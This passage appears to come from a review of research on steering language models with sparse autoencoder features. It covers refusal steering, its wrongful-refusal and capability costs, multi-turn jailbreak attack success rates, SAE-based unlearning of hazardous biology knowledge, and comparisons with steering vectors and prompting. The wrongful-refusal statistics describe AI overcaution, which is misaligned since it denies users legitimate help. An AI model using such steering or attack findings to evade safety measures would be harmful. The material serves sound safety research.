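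The system prompt didn't help the model tell the two kinds of request apart either, but it barely reduced the model's ability. It did worse than steering on XSTest, whose safe prompts contain alarming words (one asks how to kill a Python process). The prompt raised wrongful refusals there from 21.6% to 55.2%, compared with 36.4% and 45.6% for the two clamp values. The prompt did best against simulated attackers who work up to a harmful request over several turns, lowering their average success rate from 55.9% to 29.4%. Steering lowered it to 42.7% at a clamp value of 10 and 32.6% at 12. Some of the benefit at 12 may come from the model's reduced ability, since an attack succeeds only if the model can still write something harmful. The team also tried attention steering, which makes part of the model attend more to the safety prompt. It did about as much damage as clamping to 10, with MMLU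 at 56.3% and GSM8K at 69.1%, and the model refused 56.4% of safe WildGuard prompts.

### Ruling out easy explanations

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the benchmark answers of the model steered towards refusal and found none, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. Inserting the SAE doesn't explain them either. With its reconstruction in place and no feature changed, Phi-3 Mini scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to its normal results.

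The damage also extended well beyond sensitive subjects. At a clamp value of 12, scores fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, including by 13 points in elementary mathematics. The largest loss was 54 points, in world history, and the smallest was 5 points, in college mathematics, where the score had started at 35% and had little room to fall. The three history subjects, professional medicine and professional law all ended within about two points of guessing. MMLU questions in these subjects tend to be long because they quote a passage or describe a patient or a legal case. Steering acts on every token, so the damage may build up over a long question, although these scores alone can't establish that.

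Part of the fall reflects the steered model's habit of choosing C far more often than any other letter, even though the correct options are spread about evenly across A, B, C and D. A multiple-choice score can't show whether a model with this habit lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but fails to use it. But the habit can't be the whole explanation, because the score on GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice, fell by even more.

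To find out whether safety features are unusual in this respect, the team steered with feature 216, which they had found in the same refusal and which makes the model talk about Western philosophy. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model brought up Kant's noumenal self. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, it named Alan Turing as their creator. It still located the United Nations headquarters correctly. In the 250-prompt trial, steering with this feature had cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 34% and raised refusals of safe ones to 30%, effects that a philosophy feature would not be expected to have.

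Steering the philosophy feature could lower benchmark scores more than steering the refusal feature, so the losses don't seem to come from a conflict between safety and ability. Steering that strongly in any direction might cause them, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't run the benchmarks with random directions to check.

Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, showed the same pattern. With a refusal feature clamped to 2.5, it refused 80.0% of unsafe WildGuard prompts, up from 59.8%, and 11.9% of safe ones, up from 3.1%. MMLU fell from 68.0% to 59.1% and GSM8K from 78.9% to 60.7%. At a clamp value of 3, GSM8K fell to 7.1%. (The paper's main table also lists 60.65% as the share of safe XSTest prompts that Llama refused at 2.5, but this repeats the GSM8K figure for that setting. The appendix gives 8.00%, the same as without steering.)

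### How much depends on the feature and the strength

These results come from a small dictionary of 24,576 features, and mostly from steering one feature at a time. Both choices may have made steering perform worse than it could. In a dictionary this small, a direction that promotes refusal may also represent other things that a larger dictionary would split into separate features. O'Brien and colleagues, like Anthropic, think larger SAEs might steer more precisely, but an experiment with a small SAE can't test this. Anthropic's dictionary was more than a thousand times larger and steering with it still had off-target effects, so increasing the size alone is unlikely to eliminate them.

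We also can't learn much from a single feature about how the model normally refuses. At least two features in this SAE could produce refusals, and dozens were active during the one refusal the team recorded. Setting one feature to an extreme value may poorly reproduce that state.

The choice of feature mattered. On the full benchmarks, clamping feature 20528 to 12 raised refusals to 79.1% on unsafe WildGuard prompts and only 19.5% on safe ones, so the steered model separated the two kinds better than the unsteered one. GSM8K stayed at 76.9%, but MMLU fell to 57.5%. Clamping strength mattered as much. With features 20528 and 22373 both clamped to values between 4 and 6, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 53.8% to between 3.3% and 13.0%, while MMLU dropped by 3 to 7 points and GSM8K barely changed. With both clamped to 12, MMLU fell to 26.0%, which is about chance level, and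 GSM8K fell to 8.3%.

On Llama, a clamp value of 1.5 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 13 points, but it also raised wrongful refusals by about 4 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 2. Both models therefore have a somewhat effective range of clamp values. But for the feature in the main experiments, that range was nearly useless, because Phi-3 Mini's answers mostly began to change only above 10, and at 10 the model had already lost correct answers on a tenth of the MMLU questions.

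O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the existing value of feature 22373 instead of setting it to a constant, a version of one of the alternatives Anthropic suggested. Multiplying by 500 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 21.6% to 74.0%, hardly changed refusals of unsafe ones, and cut MMLU accuracy to 1.8%. That accuracy is far below chance, which suggests that most answers no longer named an option.

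### Steering only on suspect prompts

As a remedy, O'Brien and colleagues propose steering the model only when a prompt looks dangerous. In an appendix, they screened each prompt with a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier and clamped feature 22373 to 12 only if the prompt was classified as unsafe. The model then refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones, with MMLU at 66.2% and GSM8K at 84.7%. This is by far the best balance they report for Phi-3 Mini.

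Most of the benefit comes from the classifier, though. Without an SAE, a system that gave a fixed refusal to every prompt the classifier flagged would have refused at least as many unsafe prompts. It would also have refused every safe prompt flagged by mistake, whereas the steered model may still answer some of them. WildGuard's creators also made the classifier, so it may do less well on other prompts. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can fool classifiers too. They suggest steering on borderline prompts, where the classifier is unsure, which may be where steering improves most on a fixed refusal.

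### Turning features down to remove knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology from two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. They tested this with the biology part of WMDP, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma 2B. But when they removed the question and showed only the options, that model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order, so the test doesn't purely measure knowledge of biology.

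Farrell and colleagues found that turning a feature off had no useful effect. They tested Gemma 2B's feature 9163, which is active on text about evolution and natural selection, on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the feature clamped to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. The answer changed only when they clamped the feature to between −18 and −20, a magnitude nearly twice its maximum activation on the WMDP material. The model then gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 99%, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge should be unsure. The side effects were small, however, with no loss on unrelated MMLU questions down to a clamp value of −30.

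One feature covers few questions, so Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features in Gemma 2 2B, each at the tokens where it became active. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and preserve them on ordinary text. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE method hurt performance on MMLU questions about history, geography, computer science and ageing more than RMU did, but it increased the model's prediction error on ordinary web text less. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before the method could compete with RMU. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, so a drift towards one letter isn't unique to SAE steering.

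They also tested whether the steering direction matters. They kept the biology features as triggers, but whenever one became active, they pushed the model along the decoder direction of a randomly chosen feature. In Gemma 2 2B, this made the unlearning much weaker and damaged ordinary text more. In Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well. So in Gemma 2B, the biology features were useful for detecting hazardous questions, and almost any large disturbance was then enough to cause the unlearning.

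Two replies in 2025 made the clamping more selective. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tried two variants on Gemma 2 2B. The first raised the activation a biology feature needs before clamping begins. It cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 58.6% to 29.9% and MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 55.2%. The second clamped a feature labelled as refusal when biology features activated, and the two scores fell to 27.2% and 53.5%. RMU reached 31.5% on WMDP without any loss on MMLU. Khoriaty and colleagues rank the second variant slightly above RMU on a combined score of their own, but it lost the most MMLU accuracy of the three. Its result is also odd, because they clamped the refusal feature to a large negative value, which should have made the model more willing to answer if the label was accurate.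 The drop in accuracy seems to come more from disrupting the model than from steering it.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got a much better result by deciding once per prompt whether to intervene. They count the share of tokens on which any of the chosen biology features is active. If the share is higher than in 95% of ordinary texts, they clamp those features at every token, and otherwise they do nothing. They tested this on questions that Gemma 2 2B had originally answered correctly in every order of the answer choices, and required each method to keep at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 29.6%, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. This is good evidence that SAE features can be excellent detectors but, as with the classifier in the refusal experiment, it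 is weaker evidence of how precisely clamping them changes the model's behavior.

### Later tests and newer models

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) supports the idea that damage grows with the number of steered tokens. It compares steering at every token with steering only at the last token of the prompt. When every token was steered, the baseline method's best settings collapsed on MMLU and produced fragments of web addresses, while the paper's own method lost little.

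*CorrSteer* (2025), which picks features whose activity correlates with correct answers, also found fewer side effects on tasks with one-token answers. One version of the method changed 879 of Gemma 2 2B's answers on MMLU, 697 of them for the better. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, 1,108 of them for the worse. Steering with SAE features can therefore raise a test score while making fewer answers worse than fine-tuning does, when someone selects the features for that purpose. On GSM8K, where the model must write out its working, the same version made an average of 326 correct answers wrong and corrected 42, though the number made wrong varied enormously between runs.

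Larger models can also lose accuracy when steered. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, steered Gemma 3 12B with single features that had seemed to track reasoning. In three cases, its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the score stayed at 26.7% in one case and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% in the others. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the GPQA results, because two of the three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing.

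Refusal steering has improved since 2024, mostly through more complicated methods. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier SAE methods on 900 disguised harmful requests, using two small models from the Qwen3.5 family. Some methods were too weak to produce refusals. Others seemed to make the model safer only because its output had broken down, so safety scores are hard to trust without a measure of ability. Ding and colleagues' own method turns off the features that support the harmful answer to each prompt, and turns up a set of refusal features for only the first few tokens of the reply. They report that this largely preserves scores on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and that side effects become minimal when a gate limits steering to high-risk prompts.

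Wrongful refusals, at least, are probably not caused by using SAEs. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and built matching directions by averaging the decoder directions of SAE refusal features. With both methods, stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same tradeoff between the two. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited safety or said it was only a machine.

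## Small comparisons with steering vectors and prompting in 2024

Several smaller studies in 2024 compared SAE features with steering vectors, which neither Anthropic's October test nor the refusal study by O'Brien and colleagues did. The smaller studies used open models with at most nine billion parameters, and one of them also tried prompting. The features usually performed worse, but the margins varied a lot by topic and model, and in one practical programming task the features did best.

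### Changing a name inside GPT-2

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) tested SAEs on a task whose inner workings researchers had already mapped. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The answer depends on which name appears once, which appears twice, and which of the two comes first. Earlier work had found the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that handle these facts. Makelov and colleagues trained their SAEs on those heads rather than on the residual stream.

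For comparison, they built a set of features with supervision. The feature for Mary as the answer is the average activation $\mathbf{a}$ over sentences where the answer is Mary, minus the average over all sentences:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{a}\right]$$

This is nearly the difference-in-means recipe. To make the model behave as if the sentence had named Mike instead of Mary, they subtract $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}}$ and add $\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mike}}$. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does with activations copied from a sentence that really names Mike. Edit accuracy, the share of edits that succeed, was above 80% with supervised features wherever they could measure it clearly.

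SAE features don't come with known meanings, so Makelov and colleagues used a search algorithm to choose which ones to edit. For each sentence, it picked a few features to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the target. Edits using SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind could change which name came first, but they had only a small effect on the name itself. SAEs trained on general web text, as SAEs for steering normally are, often needed 32 or more feature changes to have a detectable effect. Edits that large sometimes removed almost everything the SAE had captured about the sentence. The web-text SAEs did about as well as a control SAE that was trained on the task but had random, fixed decoder directions.

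The team soon softened this verdict in a follow-up post, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), where they wrote that their choice of SAEs had been unfair to the method. Better training, a more careful search and two newer designs nearly closed the gap, even when an edit could only swap one feature for another. One of these designs, the top-k SAE, keeps a fixed number of the most active features. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) report that the newer designs are competitive with supervised features and that plain SAEs are markedly worse.

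That correction has limited relevance to steering. The successful SAEs were trained for 2,000 passes over 20,000 sentences of this one type, so they lack the main advantage of a general dictionary. The search also had access to the target activation, and anyone who has that could insert it directly. When the team chose features by what they activate on, as a user would, accuracy fell noticeably.

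Other work on GPT-2 models that year found both weaknesses and advantages in SAE features. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, found that SAE features struggled to match the model's individual neurons, which SAEs are meant to improve on. At Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda (2024), in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, used an SAE to decompose existing steering vectors for the larger GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature gave better results than the anger vector. For weddings the results were mixed, and rebuilding the vector from SAE features made it steer slightly worse.

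### Measuring what the steered model writes about

Conmy went on to help with the most detailed of these comparisons. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used an SAE to measure the effects of steering as well as to steer. They let the steered model write a large number of short texts, then fed those texts back in as ordinary input and recorded how active each SAE feature was. They did the same with texts from the unsteered model and subtracted:

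$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}\left[f(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of feature activations at one token, and each average runs over all tokens of all texts. $\mathbf{y}$ has one entry per feature, which is positive if steering made the model write more of whatever activates that feature. They computed $\mathbf{y}$ for all 16,384 features of an SAE on the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 896 texts of 32 tokens per feature.

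This method can find off-target effects that nobody thought to look for, because it uses every feature in the dictionary as a measure, whereas Anthropic had to choose its eleven measures of bias in advance. However, a measurement is hard to interpret when the feature it relies on is unclear.

Their main example, which they describe as cherry-picked, is feature 12904. It is active on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". When they steered with it, the model wrote the digits of years. The features that became more active included those for the number two, the space before a number and the last digit of a year. The month feature itself was not among the ten that rose most. It seems to help the model predict the year that often follows a day and a month. But a user who turned up a feature labeled "months" to get text about January would get numbers like 2015 instead.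 Another feature is active on the word "say", but turning it up leads the model to write "hello".

Steering with the month feature raised feature 6810 more than three times as much as any other feature. Feature 6810 is active on 45% of tokens, with no clear pattern. It also rose the most under steering with the "say" feature, so its rise may reflect a general effect of steering on the text.

Steering with some features has the effects their labels suggest. Steering with the wedding feature most increased a feature for wedding invitations and venues, followed closely by the wedding feature itself, and it also increased features for marriage, visiting family and famous couples. This is about as clean a result as one could expect, because a text about a wedding will mention such things anyway.

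### Building a vector from its measured effects

If researchers can measure what a vector does, they can also look for a vector that does what they want. Chalnev and colleagues collected the measured effects of 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE on the same layer. They then fitted a linear map from a vector $\mathbf{v}$ to its predicted effects:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}M + \mathbf{b}$$

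Column $M_j$ of the matrix gives the direction that most increases feature $j$, according to the map. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the part of the prediction that doesn't depend on the vector, so it describes what steering tends to do in any direction. To target feature $j$, they combine the two:

$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\|M\mathbf{b}\|}$$

and rescale $\mathbf{s}$ to length 1. The second term steers away from the general effects of steering.

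The penalty for affecting other features comes from the data, not the formula, because the team applied each vector at the strength that raised the model's prediction error by a fixed amount. Suppose two vectors increase the wedding feature equally per unit of length, but one disturbs so much else that it reaches the error limit at half the strength. That vector will show half the effect on the wedding feature in the data, so the map will favor the other one. Solving the equation for a vector that changes only feature $j$, the more obvious approach, did much worse.

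They steered Gemma-2-2B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, towards nine topics as it continued the opening words "I think". They generated 256 continuations of 32 tokens at each of a range of steering strengths. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how well the texts fitted the topic and how coherent they were. The score is the product of the two average ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The table gives each method's score at its best strength, and also includes results for the larger Gemma-2-9B. The steering vectors are differences in means.

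| Topic | 2B: SAE feature | 2B: steering vector | 2B: targeted vector | 9B: SAE feature | 9B: steering vector | 9B: targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.242 | 0.132 | 0.234 | 0.231 |
| Christian | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.330 | 0.155 | 0.316 | 0.277 |
| Conspiracy | 0.232 | 0.375 | 0.373 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.332 |
| French | 0.059 | 0.268 | 0.319 | 0.327 | 0.320 | 0.420 |
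| London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 | 0.112 | 0.066 | 0.314 |
| Love | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.423 | 0.116 | 0.337 | 0.271 |
| Praise | 0.265 | 0.133 | 0.284 | 0.374 | 0.197 | 0.519 |
| Wanting to die | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.187 | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.127 |
| Wedding | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 | 0.285 | 0.222 | 0.549 |
| Average | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

Unsteered text from the 2B model scored only 0.64 for coherence, so a method that put every text on topic without affecting the writing would score about 0.64 overall, not 1. On average, the plain feature reached a fifth of that score, the steering vector a third, and the targeted vector a little over half.

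On the 2B model, the plain feature beat the steering vector only for praise and weddings. The wedding result fits the measurements, since that feature strongly increases itself. For London, the feature failed almost completely and the vector did little better. Neither made the model mention the city, even at high strengths. Chalnev and colleagues don't explain this, but the month feature suggests a possible reason. A direction that the model uses after reading "London" may promote the words that tend to come next, and "London" is rarely one of them.

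On the 9B model, the plain SAE feature beat the steering vector on five of the nine topics, but its average was lower because it did badly on anger, love and Christianity. One of its wins was London, for which the SAE had no specific feature, so the team combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Across both models, the steering vector won 11 of 18 comparisons, which is weak evidence that steering vectors are better. Even on the smaller model, where it won 7 of 9, it would win at least that many about 9% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

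The evidence against decoder directions is stronger. The targeted vector beat the plain feature in 17 of 18 comparisons, which were scored by GPT-4o-mini, not the SAE. The SAE had identified the right concepts, but its decoder directions were a poor way to make the model write about them. In another experiment on the 2B model, the team applied one rotation to every feature's decoder direction and subtracted the same general-effect term, which raised the average from 0.129 to 0.312. The decoder directions therefore seem to differ from the useful ones in a partly systematic way.

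But some of the improvement may be an artifact. The subtracted term alone raised the coherence score from 0.64 to about 0.72, while random vectors never raised it. At high strengths the term also put a proper noun in almost every text, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini may score such text higher. They don't report subtracting the term from the plain features or the steering vectors, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from it.

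The targeted vectors also have side effects. When the team steered for London at well above the best strength, the model wrote almost entirely about London fashion shows and art exhibitions. Before using the method, researchers must steer the model with tens of thousands of vectors, and they can only target concepts that the SAE has a feature for. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes a successor, Feature Guided Activation Additions, that combines the approach with contrasting examples.

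The steering-vector scores come from a corrected version of the paper, after a reader found a bug in the code for that baseline. The score is also flawed because it averages each rating across texts and then multiplies the averages. If half of the texts were gibberish about weddings and the other half were fluent but about something else, both averages would be 0.5 and the score would be 0.25, almost double the plain feature's average on the 2B model, even though no text succeeded. Multiplying the ratings for each text before averaging would have avoided this.

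### Lenses, probes and prompts

Chalnev and colleagues couldn't compare steering with instructions because their models weren't trained to follow them. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared SAEs with prompting and four other methods. They used GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with public SAEs for all but Llama-2-7B.

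Two of the alternatives, the logit lens and the tuned lens, use the matrix that turns the residual stream at the end of the model into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix at a middle layer, so each token acts as a feature with an obvious label. To steer with it, Bhalla and colleagues raised the score for a token such as "coffee", then used an approximate inverse of the matrix to compute a residual stream vector that would give that score. The tuned lens works the same way but adds a learned linear correction. Bhalla and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that recognize a topic from the residual stream, and steered with the classifiers' weights. They made both the probes and the steering vectors from 200 pairs of sentences written mostly by ChatGPT.

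The ten topics were beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. Each model continued 210 open-ended prompts, such as one about a favorite dad joke, for 30 tokens. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the output. Llama-3.1-8B rated how coherent each text was and whether it suited the prompt. To check these ratings, people scored 100 outputs per model without knowing which method had produced them. The correlation between the human and Llama-3.1-8B ratings ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 Small's outputs to 0.94 for Llama-3-8B's.

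The two lenses worked best among the methods that change the model's activations. At strengths that kept coherence within one point of normal, they succeeded roughly 50% to 60% of the time. The SAEs, probes and steering vectors had clearly worse trade-offs and needed much larger changes to the residual stream. In one successful SAE example for yoga, the change was 90% of the residual stream's original length. When asked about wildlife, the model described a yoga class in a tree in Costa Rica and then began to repeat itself. The other methods also raised the probability of topic words by about ten or more times as much as steering with SAE features did.

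Prompting beat all of them. The test probably understated its lead, because it counted a prompted model as failing if the model reached the topic after the thirtieth token. A month earlier, Anthropic had found prompting and feature steering about equally specific on political questions, but its test didn't require fluent written answers. Bhalla and colleagues note that AxBench, a benchmark released in January 2025, independently produced similar results.

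They blame the SAEs' weak results mainly on labeling errors. A feature labeled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to represent beans, including coffee beans, so it only sometimes made the model mention coffee. They suspect that the probes and steering vectors picked up accidental patterns in the training sentences, even though the probes classified held-out sentences perfectly.

Labels can't be the whole explanation, because the test favored the lenses. It checked whether a particular word appeared, and the logit lens works by raising that word's score. A method that made the model write about espresso and baristas without using the word "coffee" would have failed. Bhalla and colleagues chose simple topics partly because each has a token the lens can use, and they doubt that lenses would be useful for steering in practice.

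The directions of the edits suggest another explanation. SAE edits pointed in roughly similar directions to those of steering vectors and probes, but were nearly at right angles to the lens edits, even when every method succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs, probes and steering vectors may tend to represent text the model has already processed, whereas the lenses show what it is about to produce. The month feature in Chalnev and colleagues' study clearly shows the same difference. If this explanation is right, correcting the label on a coffee feature would help a user pick a better feature, but would not help the original one make the model mention coffee.

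The SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues, unlike Templeton and colleagues, didn't add the reconstruction error back after changing a feature. Without any steering, that error was 38% of the activation's length in Gemma-2-2B and 164% in GPT-2 Small, so the SAE edits look larger than the steering alone would require. The error probably matters less for the text ratings, since reconstructed activations gave roughly as coherent output as the originals.

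The team then tried religious language, gendered language and French on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Prompting was again generally best, especially for French. The team couldn't use the logit lens for French because no single token stands for a language. None of the other methods was reliable across topics and models. One steered model, prompted for a fact about a musical instrument, wrote that the piano is a Christian Muslim, and some other outputs fell into repetition.

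Both studies used only nine or ten main topics, so one odd feature can shift an average a lot. The researchers chose topics for which SAE features were known to exist, which favors SAEs, because a real user may want something the dictionary doesn't contain. But they had no systematic way to choose among features with similar labels, and a different choice might have worked better. Texts of about 30 tokens are also too short to show whether a steered model can sustain an argument for a page, and neither study tested factual knowledge or reasoning. These experiments are therefore better evidence of whether a feature can introduce a topic than of the damage O'Brien and colleagues found on exams.

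### Stopping a model from using regular expressions

The best result for SAEs in 2024 came from *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024), a case study by the research company Tilde. It addressed a practical problem at Benchify, a company that uses language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for errors. Benchify wanted the tests written without regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, because tests that used ordinary string functions were much less likely to report errors that weren't there. The models kept using regular expressions even after Benchify tried rewording the prompt and having a second model rewrite the code.

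Karvonen and colleagues used SAE features to detect when the model was about to use a regular expression and to steer it away. They compared this with detection and steering using probes they trained on their own labeled examples. The SAE features worked best and had few side effects.

Unlike the topic tests, this task required removing something. Steering towards London changes the residual stream at every token, but here the method changes it only when the feature is active. Most of the code therefore comes from an unmodified model, and the result depends heavily on how well the encoder detects regular expressions. Muhamed and colleagues later got good results on hazardous biology questions for much the same reason.

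Prompting was also at an unusual disadvantage in Benchify's case, because the instructions were long and already contained many other requirements. When engineers changed them to deal with regular expressions, the model started to miss another requirement. In the tests by Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, the prompt only had to introduce one topic into an open-ended text, which is about the easiest task for a model trained to follow instructions. Larger models can follow more instructions at once, so this advantage for SAEs may not last.

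The probes did worse partly because it was hard to collect examples that differed only in whether they used regular expressions. Features learned from unlabeled text should help with this problem. But other interpretability researchers who discussed the result weren't sure that the difficulty was fundamental. One guessed that someone skilled at generating training data could have built better probes, and put the chance that the team had been unlucky at about 30%.

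A simpler alternative, which the team hadn't tested, came up in the same discussion. Software can easily recognize a regular expression, so one could generate code, throw away any attempt that contains one, and try again. If 10% of attempts break the rule, this takes 1.11 attempts on average. The team agreed that this was a strong baseline and would probably do well, but thought that one would have to discard whole blocks of code, because the model has often committed to using a regular expression before it writes one. The number of attempts also rises quickly as rules are added. With twenty independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, an acceptable result would take 8.2 attempts on average, compared with 1.2 if steering cut each failure rate to 1%. That calculation assumes that steering against twenty things at once would cause no new problems, which nobody had tested. Benchify didn't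 put the system into production because it was focusing on other parts of its software.

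## The AxBench benchmark of January 2025

In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and six colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, released AxBench, which tests steering on 500 concepts at a time instead of the nine or ten main topics of the 2024 comparisons. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, with the subtitle "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The results support the subtitle, but the larger finding was that prompting did far better than both the SAE features and the simplest baselines.

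### Concepts, examples and instructions

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the feature labels of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The website Neuronpedia hosts these features with their labels, such as "terms related to apple trees". They sampled 500 labels for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They used the instruction-tuned versions of both models.

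Most of the competing methods need examples, so GPT-4o-mini wrote 144 for each concept. Half answer an instruction and bring in the concept, and the other half are ordinary answers to other instructions. The SAE method doesn't use these examples, because each concept was taken from the label of an SAE feature and is paired with that feature.

The test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. The steered model answers all ten at each of 14 steering factors. Wu and colleagues use five of the instructions to find the factor with the best average score, and report the score at that factor on the other five. Every method with a steering factor can therefore use a different strength for each concept.

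### How an answer gets its score

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it brings in the concept ($c$), whether it responds to the instruction ($i$), and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$s = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$, while one with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This rule is sensible for steering because an answer fails if it is fluent but ignores the concept, or if it repeats the concept without answering the question.

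The scoring method also makes the averages easy to misread. The lowest score above 0 is 1, which an answer gets when all three ratings are 1. With an average of 0.165, at most 16.5% of answers scored above 0, so the average can't mean that most answers were slightly successful. If every successful answer was perfect, only 8.25% succeeded. Because AxBench combines the ratings for each answer before averaging, it also avoids the flaw in the score that Chalnev and colleagues used.

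### The steering results

The table gives each method's average score (out of 2) over the four settings. The last column is the share of concepts on which the method beat the SAE feature.

| Method | How it works | Score | Win rate against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to bring in the concept, which precedes the request | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | Training produces a small adjustable edit to the residual stream at several layers | 0.741 | 89.0% |
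| LoRA | Training produces small matrices that are added to the model's weights | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | Training finds one direction that both detects the concept and produces it | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | Decoder direction of the feature whose label supplied the concept | 0.165 | – |
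| SAE feature, chosen with examples | Decoder direction of the feature that best separates the labeled examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| LAT (linear artificial tomography) | Main direction of variation among differences between pairs of activations | 0.127 | 45.8% |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | Main direction of variation among activations on texts with the concept | 0.105 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | Weights of a classifier that recognizes the concept | 0.098 | 43.0% |
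| Supervised steering vector | Training finds a vector that makes the example answers more likely | 0.026 | 34.3% |

The text of the paper's third version gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for difference in means, but its results table gives the 81.8% and 58.7% shown here.

SAE features scored only 0.074 below difference in means, which scored 0.655 below prompting, a gap about nine times as large. At layer 31 of the larger model, difference in means and the SAE scored nearly the same, at 0.158 and 0.140. By the arithmetic above, at least 76% of the answers steered with difference in means scored zero, as did at least 83.5% of those steered with SAE features, so both methods are probably poor choices for this task.

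SAE features also beat four methods that learn from labeled examples, namely LAT, PCA, linear probes and supervised steering vectors, so labeled examples don't guarantee a good steering direction. The supervised steering vectors scored lowest, averaging 0.026 across the four settings, but this reflects how Wu and colleagues trained them more than what trained vectors can do. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) later trained single vectors for the same purpose, with more tuning and a randomly chosen steering factor at each training step. These vectors averaged 0.65 on the same four settings.

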